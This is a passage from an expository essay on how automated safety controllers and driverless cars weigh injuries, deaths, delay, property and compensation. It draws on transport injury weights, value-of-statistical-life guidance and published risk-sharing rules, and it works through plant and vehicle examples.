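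FMCSA, the federal agency that regulates trucks and buses, gives the same figures in its *Crash Cost Methodology 2025*. The agency starts from police reports, so it first has to convert KABCO classes into MAIS levels with a statistical table. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), the money value of a death has risen from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025, but a controller needs only the fractions to compare injuries with deaths.

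| Source | Injury class | Weight | Expected cost of waiting | Choice in the plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport | AIS 1, minor | 0.003 | 0.509 | Wait |
| US transport | AIS 2, moderate | 0.047 | 0.641 | Wait |
| US transport | AIS 3, serious | 0.105 | 0.815 | Wait |
| US transport | AIS 4, severe | 0.266 | 1.298 | Close the doors |
| US transport | AIS 5, critical | 0.593 | 2.279 | Close the doors |
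| British rail | "Specified" injury to staff | 0.125 | 0.875 | Wait |
| EU rail | Serious injury | 0.1 | 0.8 | Wait |

Classing the thirty injuries as level 4 instead of level 3 reverses the decision. Even with only 6 at level 4 and the other 24 at level 3, the average weight is 0.137 and the controller closes the doors. *Value of Statistical Life 2009 Dollars* gives older American ratios of 0.081 for level 3 and 0.201 for level 4, so the decision also reverses between those levels.

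Counting injuries also leaves less room for error in the other predictions. When only deaths count, the controller waits as long as the probability of an explosion is below 0.18. With thirty level 3 injuries included, the limit drops to 0.11, barely above the estimate of 0.1.

The usual check on such figures would miss this problem. Trottenberg and Rivkin tell analysts to repeat their calculations with higher and lower values of a statistical life, but this changes the values of deaths and injuries by the same proportion, so the ratio between them stays the same. A designer would have to vary the injury weights separately.

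Railways use broader classes. In *GB mainline railway*, RSSB, Britain's rail safety body, equates one death with 8 specified injuries to staff on duty, 40 injuries that send a passenger to hospital, or 1,000 non-severe injuries. Shock also counts, even for an unhurt witness, at a hundredth of a death if it keeps a worker off normal duties for more than seven days and a thousandth otherwise. A death counts as one only if it occurs within a year of the accident, so a worker with a specified injury who dies after thirteen months is counted as an eighth of a death.

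RSSB ran a project in 2007 and 2008, *The Weighting of Non-Fatal Injuries (T440)*, to give its weights a robust justification. It introduced the present weights in January 2021, mainly to match the injury categories in the accident-reporting regulations, according to its *Evaluating Safety through Fatalities Weighted Injuries* (2021). Under the old definitions, a broken leg counted as a tenth of a death whoever suffered it. As a result of the change, it now counts as an eighth for a member of staff on duty and a fortieth for a passenger who goes to hospital. The passenger figure may be a fair average, because many people who go to hospital have milder injuries. But a controller that used these weights to choose between the two would give the worker's broken leg five times the weight of the passenger's.

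The European Union Agency for Railways' *Fatalities and weighted serious injuries (FWSIs)* uses a single weight, counting one serious injury as 0.1 deaths and leaving out minor injuries. The European Commission set this weight by definition in a 2009 decision on railway safety targets, and Britain's rail regulator, ORR, still used the measure in its 2024 safety indicators.

The Department for Transport's *A valuation of road accidents and casualties in Great Britain* has instead based the values of both deaths and injuries on the public's willingness to pay since 1993. TRL, the Transport Research Laboratory, describes a national survey that asked people what they would pay to reduce their risk of injury. Researchers used the answers to calculate a value for each group of injuries relative to death.

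These methods measure different things. A painful month reduces quality-adjusted years by almost nothing, yet people might pay a lot to avoid it. The classes also contain different injuries. On the railway, any broken bone other than a finger, thumb or toe is a specified injury, so a simple broken wrist has a weight of 0.125, the same as an amputated arm. On the AIS, the broken wrist would usually be level 2, with a weight of 0.047.

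How accurate the weight needs to be also depends on its purpose. If a railway only wants to know whether it is becoming safer, a rough weight does little harm, because the same error enters the figures every year. A controller would apply the weight to a single decision, where the error could kill somebody.

### A car, a barrier and some pedestrians

In *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, Pickering and Burnham (2022) worked through the whole calculation for one dilemma. A driverless car is about 10 metres from a rigid barrier and cannot stop in time. It can stay on course and endanger its occupants, or swerve into pedestrians. The inputs are the car's initial speed (12, 16 or 20 metres per second), the number of occupants (none, one or two) and the number of pedestrians (none to four), all of whom count equally. The program uses these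 to predict the speed at impact and, for the barrier, how far the front of the car will crumple. It estimates the crumpling with a simple spring model that Pickering and Burnham fitted to a detailed crash simulation of a 2010 Toyota Yaris.

Speed and crumpling have different units, so each gets its own scale of five evenly spaced levels. Pedestrian impacts run from 6.7 to 24.6 metres per second and crumpling from 0.27 to 0.89 metres. Level $n$ costs $(n!)^2$, which gives 1, 4, 36, 576 and 14,400. A value between two levels gets a mixture of their costs:

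$$\text{cost} = N\left[(1-\mu)\,(n!)^2 + \mu\,((n+1)!)^2\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of people at risk and $\mu$ is the fraction of the way from level $n$ to the next.

In the main example, a car with two occupants slows from 20 to 17.3 metres per second. For pedestrians, that speed is 37% of the way from level 3 to level 4, so each costs 238 and two cost 476. Hitting the barrier would crumple the front of the car by 0.687 metres, which is 71% of the way from level 3 to level 4. Pickering and Burnham report a cost of 390 for the two occupants, less than the pedestrians' 476, so the car hits the barrier.

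The reported figure of 390 is wrong by their own formula, which gives 417 for each occupant and 834 for both. They appear to have swapped the two fractions, because using 29% in place of 71% gives exactly 390. Their figure per occupant also falls from 264 to 195 when a second person gets in, when it should rise because the extra weight makes the car crumple further. With the correct figure, the car swerves into the two pedestrians.

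The table below gives the largest number of pedestrians the car would hit to avoid the barrier in each of the three scenarios.

| Occupants | 12 m/s | 16 m/s | 20 m/s, as reported | 20 m/s, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Pickering and Burnham compare this car with one that never swerves, adding up the costs over all speeds and numbers of pedestrians. Allowing the car to swerve lowers the total from 1,406 to 1,096 with one occupant, and from 2,150 to 1,531 with two. But about three-quarters of this improvement comes from cases with no pedestrians, where the car steers into an empty space, as any driver would.

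The squared factorials are not based on injury data. Pickering and Burnham chose them to penalise severe collisions very heavily, so 400 people at level 3 count the same as one at level 5. How they align the pedestrian and occupant scales matters just as much. A pedestrian hit at about 56 km/h and an occupant of a car that has crumpled by 0.58 metres are both at level 3. The Yaris can crumple by 0.59 metres before anything intrudes on the passengers. Pickering and Burnham cite a British study of 108 cases in which 89% of pedestrians hit at 50 to 60 km/h had severe injuries and 11% died. Treating the pedestrian and the occupant as equally harmed favours the people in the car, although the program officially values everyone equally.

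### Whether a machine can tell

A car may not have enough information to weigh injuries against deaths. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, argue that it is currently impossible to predict whether a crash will kill a particular road user or seriously injure them. The car has no information on how many people are in another vehicle, where they are sitting, or whether they have seat belts and airbags. It has rough information on the type of road user in front of it, their weight, and the likely speed and angle of impact. Geisslinger and colleagues conclude that weighing a serious injury against a death is obsolete for their motion planner. They measure harm mainly by kinetic energy, up to a maximum.

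They are right about individual crashes, but a controller doesn't need to know which outcome will happen. If a collision has a 10% chance of killing somebody and a 60% chance of seriously injuring them, the expected harm is $0.1 + 0.6w$, and the designer still has to choose $w$.

Using kinetic energy doesn't avoid the choice either. Energy rises with the square of speed, so a planner that uses it treats one pedestrian hit at 55 km/h as equal to 4.84 pedestrians hit at 25 km/h. In the 108 British cases, a third of the pedestrians hit at 20 to 30 km/h had severe injuries and none died. Without counting slight injuries, the harm is equal only if a severe injury has a weight of about 0.16. The same comparison between 35 and 55 km/h gives about 0.07. The exact figures are unreliable with so few cases, but the planner clearly has a severity weight that nobody chose and that changes with speed.

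Recent research on predicting injuries gives Geisslinger and colleagues some support. In *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) used 1,477 crashes of automated vehicles reported to American regulators. Severe outcomes were so rare that the top class was "moderate-plus", which would cover everything from 0.047 to 1 on the American weights. They generated artificial records of the rarer classes and used a committee of models built only from real crashes to reject the implausible ones. This made the predictions more balanced across classes and improved the detection of minor injuries, but no such filter can separate deaths from moderate injuries when both are in the same class.

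More data would help only if researchers put deaths and serious injuries in separate classes. *Predicting and Explaining Traffic Crash Severity Through Crash Feature Selection* (2025) draws on over 2.3 million vehicle records from Ohio but puts suspected serious injuries and deaths in one class. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) does the same in a study of cars that brake for traffic they cannot see, and counts any injury that needs a hospital stay as severe. A combined class is good enough to show that one braking system is better than another, but it would be no use in the plant, where the decision depends on the difference between a serious injury and a death.

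*EPSM* (2025), which scores how dangerous a self-driving car's perception errors are, does distinguish deaths from serious injuries. It uses one probability that a person dies and another that they die or are seriously injured, but then converts these to a score between 0 and 1 using thresholds. If death is at least 50% likely, the score is 0.8 or more. Otherwise, if death or serious injury is at least 50% likely, the score is between 0.4 and 0.8 and depends only on that probability. Two collisions that each have a 60% chance of killing or seriously injuring somebody therefore both score 0.48, even if the chance of death is 1% in one and 49% in the other. Multiplying each probability by a weight would have given them different scores.

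The same gap appears outside driving. *Assessing transferred energy in drone impacts using rigid impactor tests* compares several ways to predict what happens when a drone hits somebody's head. The models based on kinetic energy predict the probability of death, while those from the car industry predict only injuries of AIS levels 2 to 4. Even a close correlation between the two kinds of prediction would not show how many injuries to expect for each death.

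Predicting injuries more precisely would also penalise people for protecting themselves, because the controller would hit a cyclist with a helmet rather than one without.

### Many small injuries against one death

If minor injuries have any positive weight, enough of them outweigh a death. With the American weight of 0.003 it takes 334, and with the British railway weight of 0.001 just over 1,000. The EU's measure gives minor injuries no weight, so no number of them outweighs a death.

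Suppose the plant explosion would still kill five people but, instead of seriously injuring thirty, would shatter windows across a nearby town and leave $n$ people with minor cuts. The expected loss from waiting is then $0.1(5 + nw)$, which equals 0.9 when $n = 4/w$. Under the American weight, the controller would shut the doors on the worker if at least 1,334 people would be cut. Under the British weight, the threshold would be more than 4,000, and under the EU measure the controller would always wait.

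Many people find it monstrous to let someone die to prevent any number of cuts. T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped under equipment in a television station, receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many millions are watching, because no single viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as his. On this view, harms can be weighed against each other only if they are roughly comparable in severity. Thirty serious burns could count against the worker's life, but cuts could not.

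The difficulty with this view is that small steps lead from minor injuries to death. Most people would agree that two critical injuries are worse than one death, or at least that some modest number are. Three severe injuries might be worse than one critical injury, three serious ones worse than one severe, three moderate ones worse than one serious, and sixteen minor ones worse than one moderate. The American weights support every step. Together, the steps imply that 864 minor injuries are worse than a death. Somebody who rejects this conclusion has to reject one of the steps, or deny that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. A machine with an ordinary utility function cannot deny this, because it ranks outcomes by the numbers it assigns them.

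Part of the problem may be that the weights for minor injuries are too high. A weight of 0.003 means that a minor injury is as bad as a 1-in-333 chance of death, and few people would take that chance to avoid a graze. For a person with 40 years left, it equals the loss of about 44 days in full health. That is plausible for a strained neck that aches for months but absurd for a small cut, and both are level 1 on the AIS. Splitting that level would remove many of the worst results. Scanlon's objection would remain, because it applies to any positive weight.

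A designer who shares his objection could rank outcomes by deaths first and use injuries only to break ties. This fails when outcomes are uncertain, because two actions almost never have exactly the same expected number of deaths. Injuries would hardly ever affect the choice, and the controller would allow a thousand amputations to reduce one person's risk of death by one in a million. Geisslinger and colleagues describe a similar failure in a rule that considers only the greatest possible harm. A controller following that rule would inflict a harm of 0.99 on any number of people for certain rather than expose one person to a 1% chance of a harm of 1.

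Another option is to cap the total weight of minor injuries, for example at half a death per emergency. Cuts alone could then never outweigh a life. But once the cap is reached, further minor injuries add no weight, so the controller has no reason to prevent another thousand of them. The result also depends on what counts as one emergency. Ten small explosions counted separately could add up to five deaths' worth of cuts, while a single explosion that caused the same injuries would count as half a death.

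The choice comes up more often in mild situations than in disasters. An automated train might detect something on the track that has a 1% chance of being a person whom only hard braking would save. Braking hard would throw twenty standing passengers to the floor and bruise them. By the British railway weights, the bruises count as 0.02 deaths and the risk to the person as 0.01, so the train should not brake hard. If minor injuries had no weight, the train should brake hard even when the chance is one in a million, which would mean bruising passengers for almost every shadow on the line.

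## Money, delay and compensation

A train that brakes hard for a shadow on the line makes several hundred people late, and an explosion in a plant kills people and destroys machinery. A controller can weigh delay and damage against a risk to life only if all of them are measured on the same scale, and governments use money as that scale.

### The value of a statistical life

Nobody can say what sum they would accept to be killed, so economists ask what people will pay to make a small risk smaller. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) gives the example of a woman who would pay $1,000 to cut her yearly risk of death by 1 in 10,000. If 10,000 people each paid that much, they would spend $10 million between them and prevent one expected death:

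$$\text{value of a statistical life} = \frac{\$1{,}000}{1/10{,}000} = \$10 \text{ million}$$

The life is "statistical" because nobody knows which of the 10,000 would have died.

In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts valued a life by the victim's expected earnings. That gives a retired person a value close to nothing, and the department notes that people do not value their family and friends mainly for what they earn. Economists now survey people about what they would pay to reduce a risk, or study real choices, such as how much extra employers must pay to fill dangerous jobs. People in surveys do not reliably offer more for a larger reduction in risk, and they tend to promise more than they would spend. Researchers who study wages assume that workers know how dangerous their jobs are, and have to separate the extra pay for danger from everything else that affects wages.

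The American figure comes from wage studies that use a complete census of deaths at work. The department found 15 such studies, with estimates as high as $36 million. It discarded six, two of them because their estimates were implausibly high, and averaged the other nine to get a 2012 value of $9.1 million. Adjusted for rising prices and incomes, that value is now $14.2 million. In Australia, the Office of Impact Analysis, in *Value of statistical life* (2026), recommends A$5.9 million for a life and A$253,000 for a year of life. It took both figures from a 2007 review of earlier research and raised them in line with wages. The two figures are consistent, because A$253,000 a year for 40 years, discounted at 3% a year, comes to about A$5.85 million.

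These values apply only to small risks. At $1,000 for each 1 in 10,000 risk of death removed, escaping a 90% chance of death would cost $9 million, which hardly anyone could pay. The department warns that the proportion fails once the payment takes up much of a person's income. A controller therefore cannot treat $14.2 million as the price at which the worker behind the fire doors would agree to die. The figure makes more sense at the design stage, when each employee has only a tiny chance of being that worker.

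### Delay and property

Rules that make travel safer sometimes make it slower. This is one reason the US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* sets a value on time, as a percentage of hourly income. The department's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) uses 2024 values of $21.80 for an hour of one person's time and $13.7 million for a death. One death therefore counts the same as about 628,000 hours of delay, or 72 continuous years.

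The department's worked example is a level crossing where seven people have died in ten years and 1,000 cars a day wait two minutes each. Taking the road over or under the railway would save time worth $403,155 a year and, if it prevented every death, lives worth $9.59 million a year. Preventing deaths accounts for 96% of the benefit, even though on average fewer than one person a year dies at the crossing and more than half a million wait there.

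A controller can use the same figures. Suppose an automated train with 500 passengers detects an object ahead, and an unplanned stop would delay each passenger by five minutes. The total delay is valued at about $908, the same as a 1-in-15,000 chance of a death. Leaving injuries aside, the train should stop if there is a greater chance than that of the object being a person whom stopping would save. Adding up delays this way is open to Scanlon's objection about the football viewers, since no passenger loses more than five minutes. But a controller has to give delay some weight. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, points out that a driverless car that followed Asimov's first law literally might never leave the driveway, because entering traffic always carries some risk of injuring someone.

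Property works in the same way. Suppose the explosion would also destroy a plant worth $V$ million dollars. If the controller counts deaths and property but not injuries, the two options tie when

$$0.9 \times 14.2 = 0.5 \times 14.2 + 0.1V$$

which gives a $V$ of 56.8. The controller waits for the worker if the plant is worth less than $56.8 million and closes the doors if it is worth more. If it also counts the thirty injuries, at the American weight for level 3, the threshold drops to about $12 million.

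### Richer and poorer countries

People with more money will pay more for the same reduction in risk, so the value of a statistical life rises with income. In *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, Viscusi and Masterman (2017) used 953 estimates from 68 labour-market studies to measure the income elasticity, which is the percentage by which the value rises when income rises by 1%. They found an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and slightly more than 1 in other countries. They then scaled an American value of $9.6 million in proportion to income for 189 countries. The last column of the table applies their values to the fire doors, again without the injuries.

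| Country | Yearly income per person | Value of a statistical life | Plant value above which the doors close |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $55,980 | $9.63 million | $38.5 million |
| Germany | $45,940 | $7.90 million | $31.6 million |
| China | $7,930 | $1.36 million | $5.5 million |
| India | $1,600 | $275,000 | $1.1 million |
| Burundi | $260 | $45,000 | $180,000 |

A controller using local values to guard a $5 million plant would therefore wait for the worker in Ohio and shut the doors on the worker in India, even though the building, the fire and the predictions were identical. The figures for poor countries are also sensitive to the elasticity. Raising it from 1 to 1.1, about what Viscusi and Masterman found outside the United States, lowers the Indian value to roughly $193,000. Official values can differ widely even between rich countries. Britain's transport ministry used $2.3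 million in 2015, whereas Viscusi and Masterman's method gives $7.4 million.

If everyone at a site is assigned the same value and only deaths are at stake, the value cancels out and doesn't affect the choice. Assigning values by nationality instead of by site is much worse. On a ship with a mixed crew, a controller using the table's figures would let 28 Indian sailors die to save one German.

A serious argument for local values is that a government in Burundi that used the American figure would have to spend money on small reductions in accident risk when its citizens might need food or clinics more. The argument holds when the people who bear the risk also keep the money, but it fails when the controller endangers local workers to save a foreign company's property, because the workers get nothing from the saving.

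The US Department of Transportation uses a single value of a statistical life, whatever the income or age of the people affected. A manufacturer that sells controllers in many countries could likewise use one value in all of them. Its machines would then cause more delay and damage to protect lives in poor countries than local people might choose, but they would not be more likely to sacrifice a worker because his neighbours were poor.

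### Insurers' damage estimates

Goodall objects to using insurers' estimates of crash costs as a ready-made scale, because a car that minimised this cost would hit the cheaper of two vehicles. In a severe crash, it would hit the car with the better safety rating, or a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without. The car would therefore target people who had paid for protection. Goodall wants a safety metric that is independent of insurance standards, and suggests starting from the values doctors use to decide who receives an organ transplant.

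The car aims at cheap vehicles because repair bills differ. A designer can prevent this by giving every vehicle the same standard value. But any function that minimises expected injury will still steer the car toward a helmeted rider rather than one without a helmet, whether or not the function includes money. To prevent that, the designer would have to make the controller ignore helmets and accept somewhat more injuries.

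Goodall also proposes general rules, including that property damage is preferable to injury. If this rule were absolute, a car would have to demolish a house to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of bruising someone, so the designer still has to decide how much property damage to accept for a given reduction in the risk of injury.

### Prices that nobody stated

Manufacturers have a reason to favour their own passengers, and Goodall warns that they could hide such a preference in a neural network, where only years of crash statistics would reveal it. *Ethics2vec* (Bontempi, 2025) describes a way to infer a machine's priorities from its behaviour, by assuming that its choices are optimal under some set of weights and then working out those weights.

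The simplest case is a car that either brakes for an object or drives on. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 objects it meets are people and the rest are things like plastic bags. A slightly more cautious setting would make it brake for one more person and 2,000 more bags. If the present setting is the best one by the car's own weights, then failing to brake for a person must count about the same as 2,000 needless stops. Bontempi writes this as

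$$\frac{L_{FP}}{L_{FN}} = \frac{d\,\text{TPR}}{d\,\text{FPR}} \times \frac{P_P}{P_N}$$

where $L_{FP}$ is the loss from a needless stop and $L_{FN}$ the loss from failing to stop for a person. TPR is the share of people the car brakes for, FPR is the share of harmless objects it brakes for, and $P_P$ and $P_N$ are the proportions of people and harmless objects. With the invented numbers, the right-hand side is 1/2,000. If a needless stop costs $10, the car has put a price of $20,000 on hitting somebody, though that figure appears nowhere in its software. Bontempi simulated 20 machines with different loss ratios and recovered the ratios from records of their decisions.

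Speed needs a different version, because a car can choose any speed within a range. Driving faster raises the probability of an accident, $r_1$, and lowers the probability of arriving late, $r_2$. If the car's speeds $u$ are the best ones for the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, a small change of speed must make the weighted total neither better nor worse, so

$$\frac{w_1}{w_2} = -\frac{\sum_t dr_2/du}{\sum_t dr_1/du}$$

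with the sums running over the moments $t$ of the trip. Bontempi's printed formula divides at each moment and then adds up the ratios. This does not follow from the line before it, and on a trip of four identical steps it would make the weight on accidents four times too large.

Suppose driving 1 km/h faster would raise the chance of an accident by 1 in a million and cut the chance of being late by 1 in 1,000. A car that settles on its present speed treats an accident as 1,000 times as bad as lateness. If lateness costs its passenger $50, the implied price of an accident is $50,000. Bontempi tried this method on ten simulated driving styles for a 250 km trip with a four-hour limit. The aggressive styles raised the accident risk a lot for small reductions in the risk of being late, while the careful ones increased speed only when it made lateness much less likely.

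The same driving software can imply a different price for an accident when the car is used somewhere else. Bontempi imagines a car trained in the Arizona desert, where collisions are unlikely, and then used in the centre of Naples. If an extra 1 km/h adds ten times as much accident risk in Naples and saves the same amount of time, the same driving style implies a price of $5,000 per accident instead of $50,000. An Italian owner who is happy with how the car drives has accepted the lower price, probably without knowing it.

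Such a price is weaker evidence about what the designer wanted. A car with poor sensors may brake too rarely, and so get a low price from the method, even if its designer gave human life an enormous weight. The analyst also needs to know how each risk changes with speed, which Bontempi's simulation takes as given, and has to list everything the car trades off. If the car slows down to avoid speeding fines and the analyst leaves fines out, the method will overstate the weight the car puts on accidents. Still, a regulator could use the method to find cars whose implied price is a thousandth of the official one, and ask the manufacturer why.

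### What compensation is for

Compensation measures the financial loss to the company that operates a machine, which can differ greatly from the harm done. Apart from legal costs, it only transfers money from one party to another, so a utility function that counted both the injury and the payout would count the same harm twice.

Compensation can partly make up for an injury, but after a death it can only go to someone other than the victim. It can replace an injured person's lost wages and pay for a carer or a wheelchair ramp, and Sugarman (2015), in *Tort damages for non-economic losses*, notes that victims in most of the world can also recover damages for non-financial harms. A controller that scores how people end up could reasonably give an injury less weight if the victim will actually receive money that improves their life.

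Compensation can also help make a risk acceptable before anything goes wrong. Workers who take extra pay for a dangerous job have agreed to the danger, at least if they understood it and had other options. Pedestrians have not agreed to the danger from the drivers around them. *Trolleys, Risk and Consequences*, an essay by a former member of Google's self-driving car project, describes the arrangement societies have reached instead. The law forbids drivers to expose others to unusual risks, so a driver can get a speeding ticket without hurting anybody. But a driver who kills someone by accident, within the normal risks of careful driving, is not punished, and an insurer pays the compensation.

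The essay puts the ordinary risk of driving in the United States at 0.013 deaths per million miles, or about 18 cents a mile at $14.2 million per death. Paying that amount does not give anyone the right to drive dangerously, and a rich driver may not speed by paying more. A machine should be allowed to operate only if payment is guaranteed and the risk it creates stays within a set limit.

### Could pay and did pay

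Economists often judge policies by a test named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change passes if the people who gain from it could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off, even if they never pay that compensation. Suppose a city lets delivery robots drive faster, which saves customers time worth $3 million and exposes pedestrians to extra risk that they would pay $2 million to avoid. The change passes because the customers could pay the pedestrians $2.5 million and both groups would gain. If the customers paid nothing, the change would still pass, but the pedestrians would be worse off.

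A controller that adds up everybody's gains and losses in money applies this test, because it lets one person's dollar gain cancel another's dollar loss. The test also favours the rich, who can offer more for the same convenience. Using one value of a statistical life for everybody removes part of this bias, but valuing each traveller's time by their own income would restore some of it.

In an emergency, the test can fail to show which option is better. If the fire doors start open, the other four people can justify closing them only by offering the worker enough to accept a rise in his chance of death from 10% to 90%, and probably no sum would do. If the doors start closed, the worker can justify opening them only by compensating each of the four for a 10% chance of death. That comes to $5.7 million in total at the official value, and they would probably ask for more at so high a risk. Unless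 the worker is very rich, neither change passes, so the test favours whichever position the doors start in.

### When a death costs less than an injury

An operator might tell its controller to minimise expected payouts, on the assumption that courts make worse harms more expensive. Suppose the award is 1 million for a death and 4 million for an injury that needs lifelong care, and that all thirty injuries in the plant are of this kind. The expected payouts are

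$$\text{A: } 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9 \text{ million}$$

$$\text{B: } 0.1 \times (5 \times 1 + 30 \times 4) = 12.5 \text{ million}$$

and the controller closes the doors, choosing 0.9 expected deaths over 0.5.

That result alone does not prove the awards wrong, since the controller would also close the doors if it counted the thirty injuries at the American weight for level 4. The error is easier to see in a smaller explosion that would injure three people and kill nobody. The expected payout from waiting is 1.2 million, so the controller still closes the doors, giving the worker a 90% chance of death to avoid a 10% chance of three injuries. At the level 4 weight, that risk of injury counts as only 0.08 expected deaths. A car that followed the same principle would not brake for a pedestrian if braking would turn a death into a lifelong injury, because the payout for a death is 3 million lower.

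Chinese drivers have faced an incentive of this kind. The Truth About Cars' *In China, It's Cheaper To Kill Than It Is To Maim* (2015) summarises an article by Geoffrey Sant, who teaches law at Fordham University, about drivers who killed people they had already hit to avoid paying for a lifetime of medical care. The China Project's *The laws that prompt motorists to kill injured accident victims* describes several such cases. In one that The World reported in *China* (2011), a student named Yao Jiaxin hit a waitress with his car and then stabbed her to death. He said he had feared that she and her family would "badger me and my family endlessly for compensation". We can't tell from a handful of cases how common this is, and most drivers would be horrified by the idea. Yao was also sentenced to death, whereas a controller that counted only payouts would ignore the criminal law.

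Chinese courts also awarded less compensation for some victims than for others. Lam (2007), in *China*, reports on a businessman with a rural household registration who died in a traffic accident. The district court awarded 78,600 yuan, about $10,000. His lawyer appealed for "same life same price" and got 176,530 yuan. A machine that minimised payouts at those two rates would have let two rural residents die to avoid one death at the higher rate.

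The gap between urban and rural compensation in China came from guidance that the Supreme People's Court issued in 2003 (Caixin Global, *Supreme Court Takes Aim at Urban-Rural Discrimination in Personal Injury Payouts*, 2021). A rural victim recovered only a fraction of what an urban victim received for the same injury (China Justice Observer, 2022). These rules took effect in May 2004, and the court introduced a single standard on 1 May 2022. Over those 18 years, controllers built to minimise payouts could have discriminated against rural victims without anybody having programmed them to.

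### Leaving compensation to the law

The law mostly determines who pays, and the amount follows the ordinary rules on damages. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Manufacturers must pay for harm caused by a defect even if they were not careless. The victim must prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them, but a court may presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

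Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays first when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. It can then reclaim the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. In the United States the rules vary by state, but victims can generally sue for negligence or for a defective product. Many courts judge a design by asking whether a safer one was available at a reasonable cost. New Zealand has gone furthest in separating payment from fault by replacing lawsuits over accidental injuries with a general compensation scheme, as Sugarman notes.

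These differences are a strong reason to keep payouts out of the utility function. A controller that minimised its operator's legal bills would behave differently on each side of a border. In New Zealand it might have no reason to avoid injuring people, unless accidents raised the operator's contributions to the scheme. Unlike a controller, a court can also wait until it knows what the victim needs.

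Keeping the two apart also lets a victim receive compensation when the machine chose correctly. If the plant's controller rightly shut the doors and the worker died, his family would have as strong a claim to support as if the controller had made a mistake. A rule that pays only for defects might give them nothing from the manufacturer, so they would depend on the employer or its insurer. The British rule for cars is better here because the victim has to show that the car caused the accident, but not that it was defective.

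Even if the utility function excludes payouts, a manufacturer that pays four times as much for an injury as for a death has a reason to adjust its severity weights to reduce its bills. The law could correct this by making operators pay the state an extra charge for each death. If a lifelong injury costs 4 million and has a weight of 0.266 relative to a death, a death should cost about 15 million, so the charge would be about 14 million on top of the 1 million award. Regulators could also inspect the weights directly, or estimate them from the machine's behaviour with a method like Bontempi's.

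One argument for putting compensation back into the utility function is that an insured loss does less lasting harm. Suppose a runaway truck must hit one of two empty houses that would cost the same to rebuild. One owner is insured and could rebuild, while the other would lose everything. Hitting the insured house would therefore do less lasting harm. But a truck programmed to choose this way would steer towards people's houses because they had bought insurance, much as Goodall's car steers towards people because they had bought a helmet.

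## Uncertain outcomes and the sharing of risk

Whether an expected harm is acceptable can depend on who bears it. Suppose a factory can run a process in two ways. The first gives each of its 1,000 workers a 1-in-1,000 chance of death. The second is certain to kill one worker, whom the managers could name in advance. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases. Some workers would accept the first process for extra pay, but hardly anyone would agree to be the worker killed by the second. A controller that only minimises expected harm would rate the two processes equally.

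Ordinary driving also involves choices about who bears a risk, though usually nobody gets hurt. Geisslinger and colleagues describe a driverless car passing between a cyclist and a truck. Moving towards the truck puts more of the risk on the car's own passengers, because the truck is so much heavier, while moving towards the cyclist puts more of it on the cyclist.

### Three rules

Geisslinger and colleagues turn three principles for sharing risk into formulas. Person $i$'s risk from action $a$ is $R_i(a) = p_i(a)\,H_i(a)$, where $p_i$ is the probability of a collision and $H_i$ is the harm it would do to that person, from 0 to 1. The three scores are

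$$J_S(a) = \sum_i R_i(a)$$

$$J_E(a) = \sum_{i<j} \left|R_i(a) - R_j(a)\right|$$

$$J_M(a) = \max_i H_i(a)$$

and in each case the controller takes the action with the lowest score. The sum rule uses $J_S$, the total risk. The equality rule uses $J_E$, which compares every pair of people and adds up the gaps between their risks. The maximin rule uses $J_M$, the greatest harm that anybody could suffer, however unlikely it is.

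Each rule gives terrible answers in some cases. The equality rule ranks the certain deaths of two people above a 1% chance that one of them suffers a harm of 0.01, because the deaths harm both equally. The maximin rule, as we saw with injuries, would allow almost fatal harm to any number of people to avoid a 1% chance of one death. The sum rule ignores how the harm is distributed. In one of Geisslinger and colleagues' cases, a car must hit either one person, who will die, or five people, who will each suffer a harm of 0.2. The total harm is 1 either way, so the sum rule ranks the options equally, while the other two rules favour hitting the five. If the injuries were slightly worse, at 0.21 each, the sum rule would require hitting the one person.

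Their solution is to combine the scores:

$$J = w_S J_S + w_E J_E + w_M J_M$$

The weights set how much each principle counts, and the published formula also discounts later risks. Geisslinger and colleagues test the formula on the trolley problem, in which a vehicle must kill either one person or five. The equality score is 5 for both options and the maximin score is 1 for both, so the vehicle saves the five if total risk has any positive weight. But the equality scores tie only because the calculation leaves out the people in the car. With one unhurt passenger included, the equality scores are 6 for killing one person and 10 for killing five.

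### The rules in the plant

The plant explosion would kill five people and seriously injure thirty others. The table shows the scores for closing the doors immediately and for waiting, using two of the severity weights that governments use or have used.

| Score | Close the doors | Wait, injury weight 0.1 | Wait, injury weight 0.266 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.298 |
| Summed pairwise differences | 30.6 | 13.5 | 11.0 |
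| Highest individual risk | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Greatest possible harm | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a weight of 0.1, the first three scores all favour waiting. With a weight of 0.266, the sum rule favours closing the doors on the worker, while equality and the highest individual risk still favour waiting.

The last row is the maximin rule as Geisslinger and colleagues define it. It does not favour either option, because somebody might die under both. Minimising the highest individual risk is more useful here, and it also avoids their counterexample, since a certain harm of 0.99 is a much higher risk than a 1% chance of death. But following this rule would mean exposing a thousand people to a 49% risk of death to spare one person a 50% risk.

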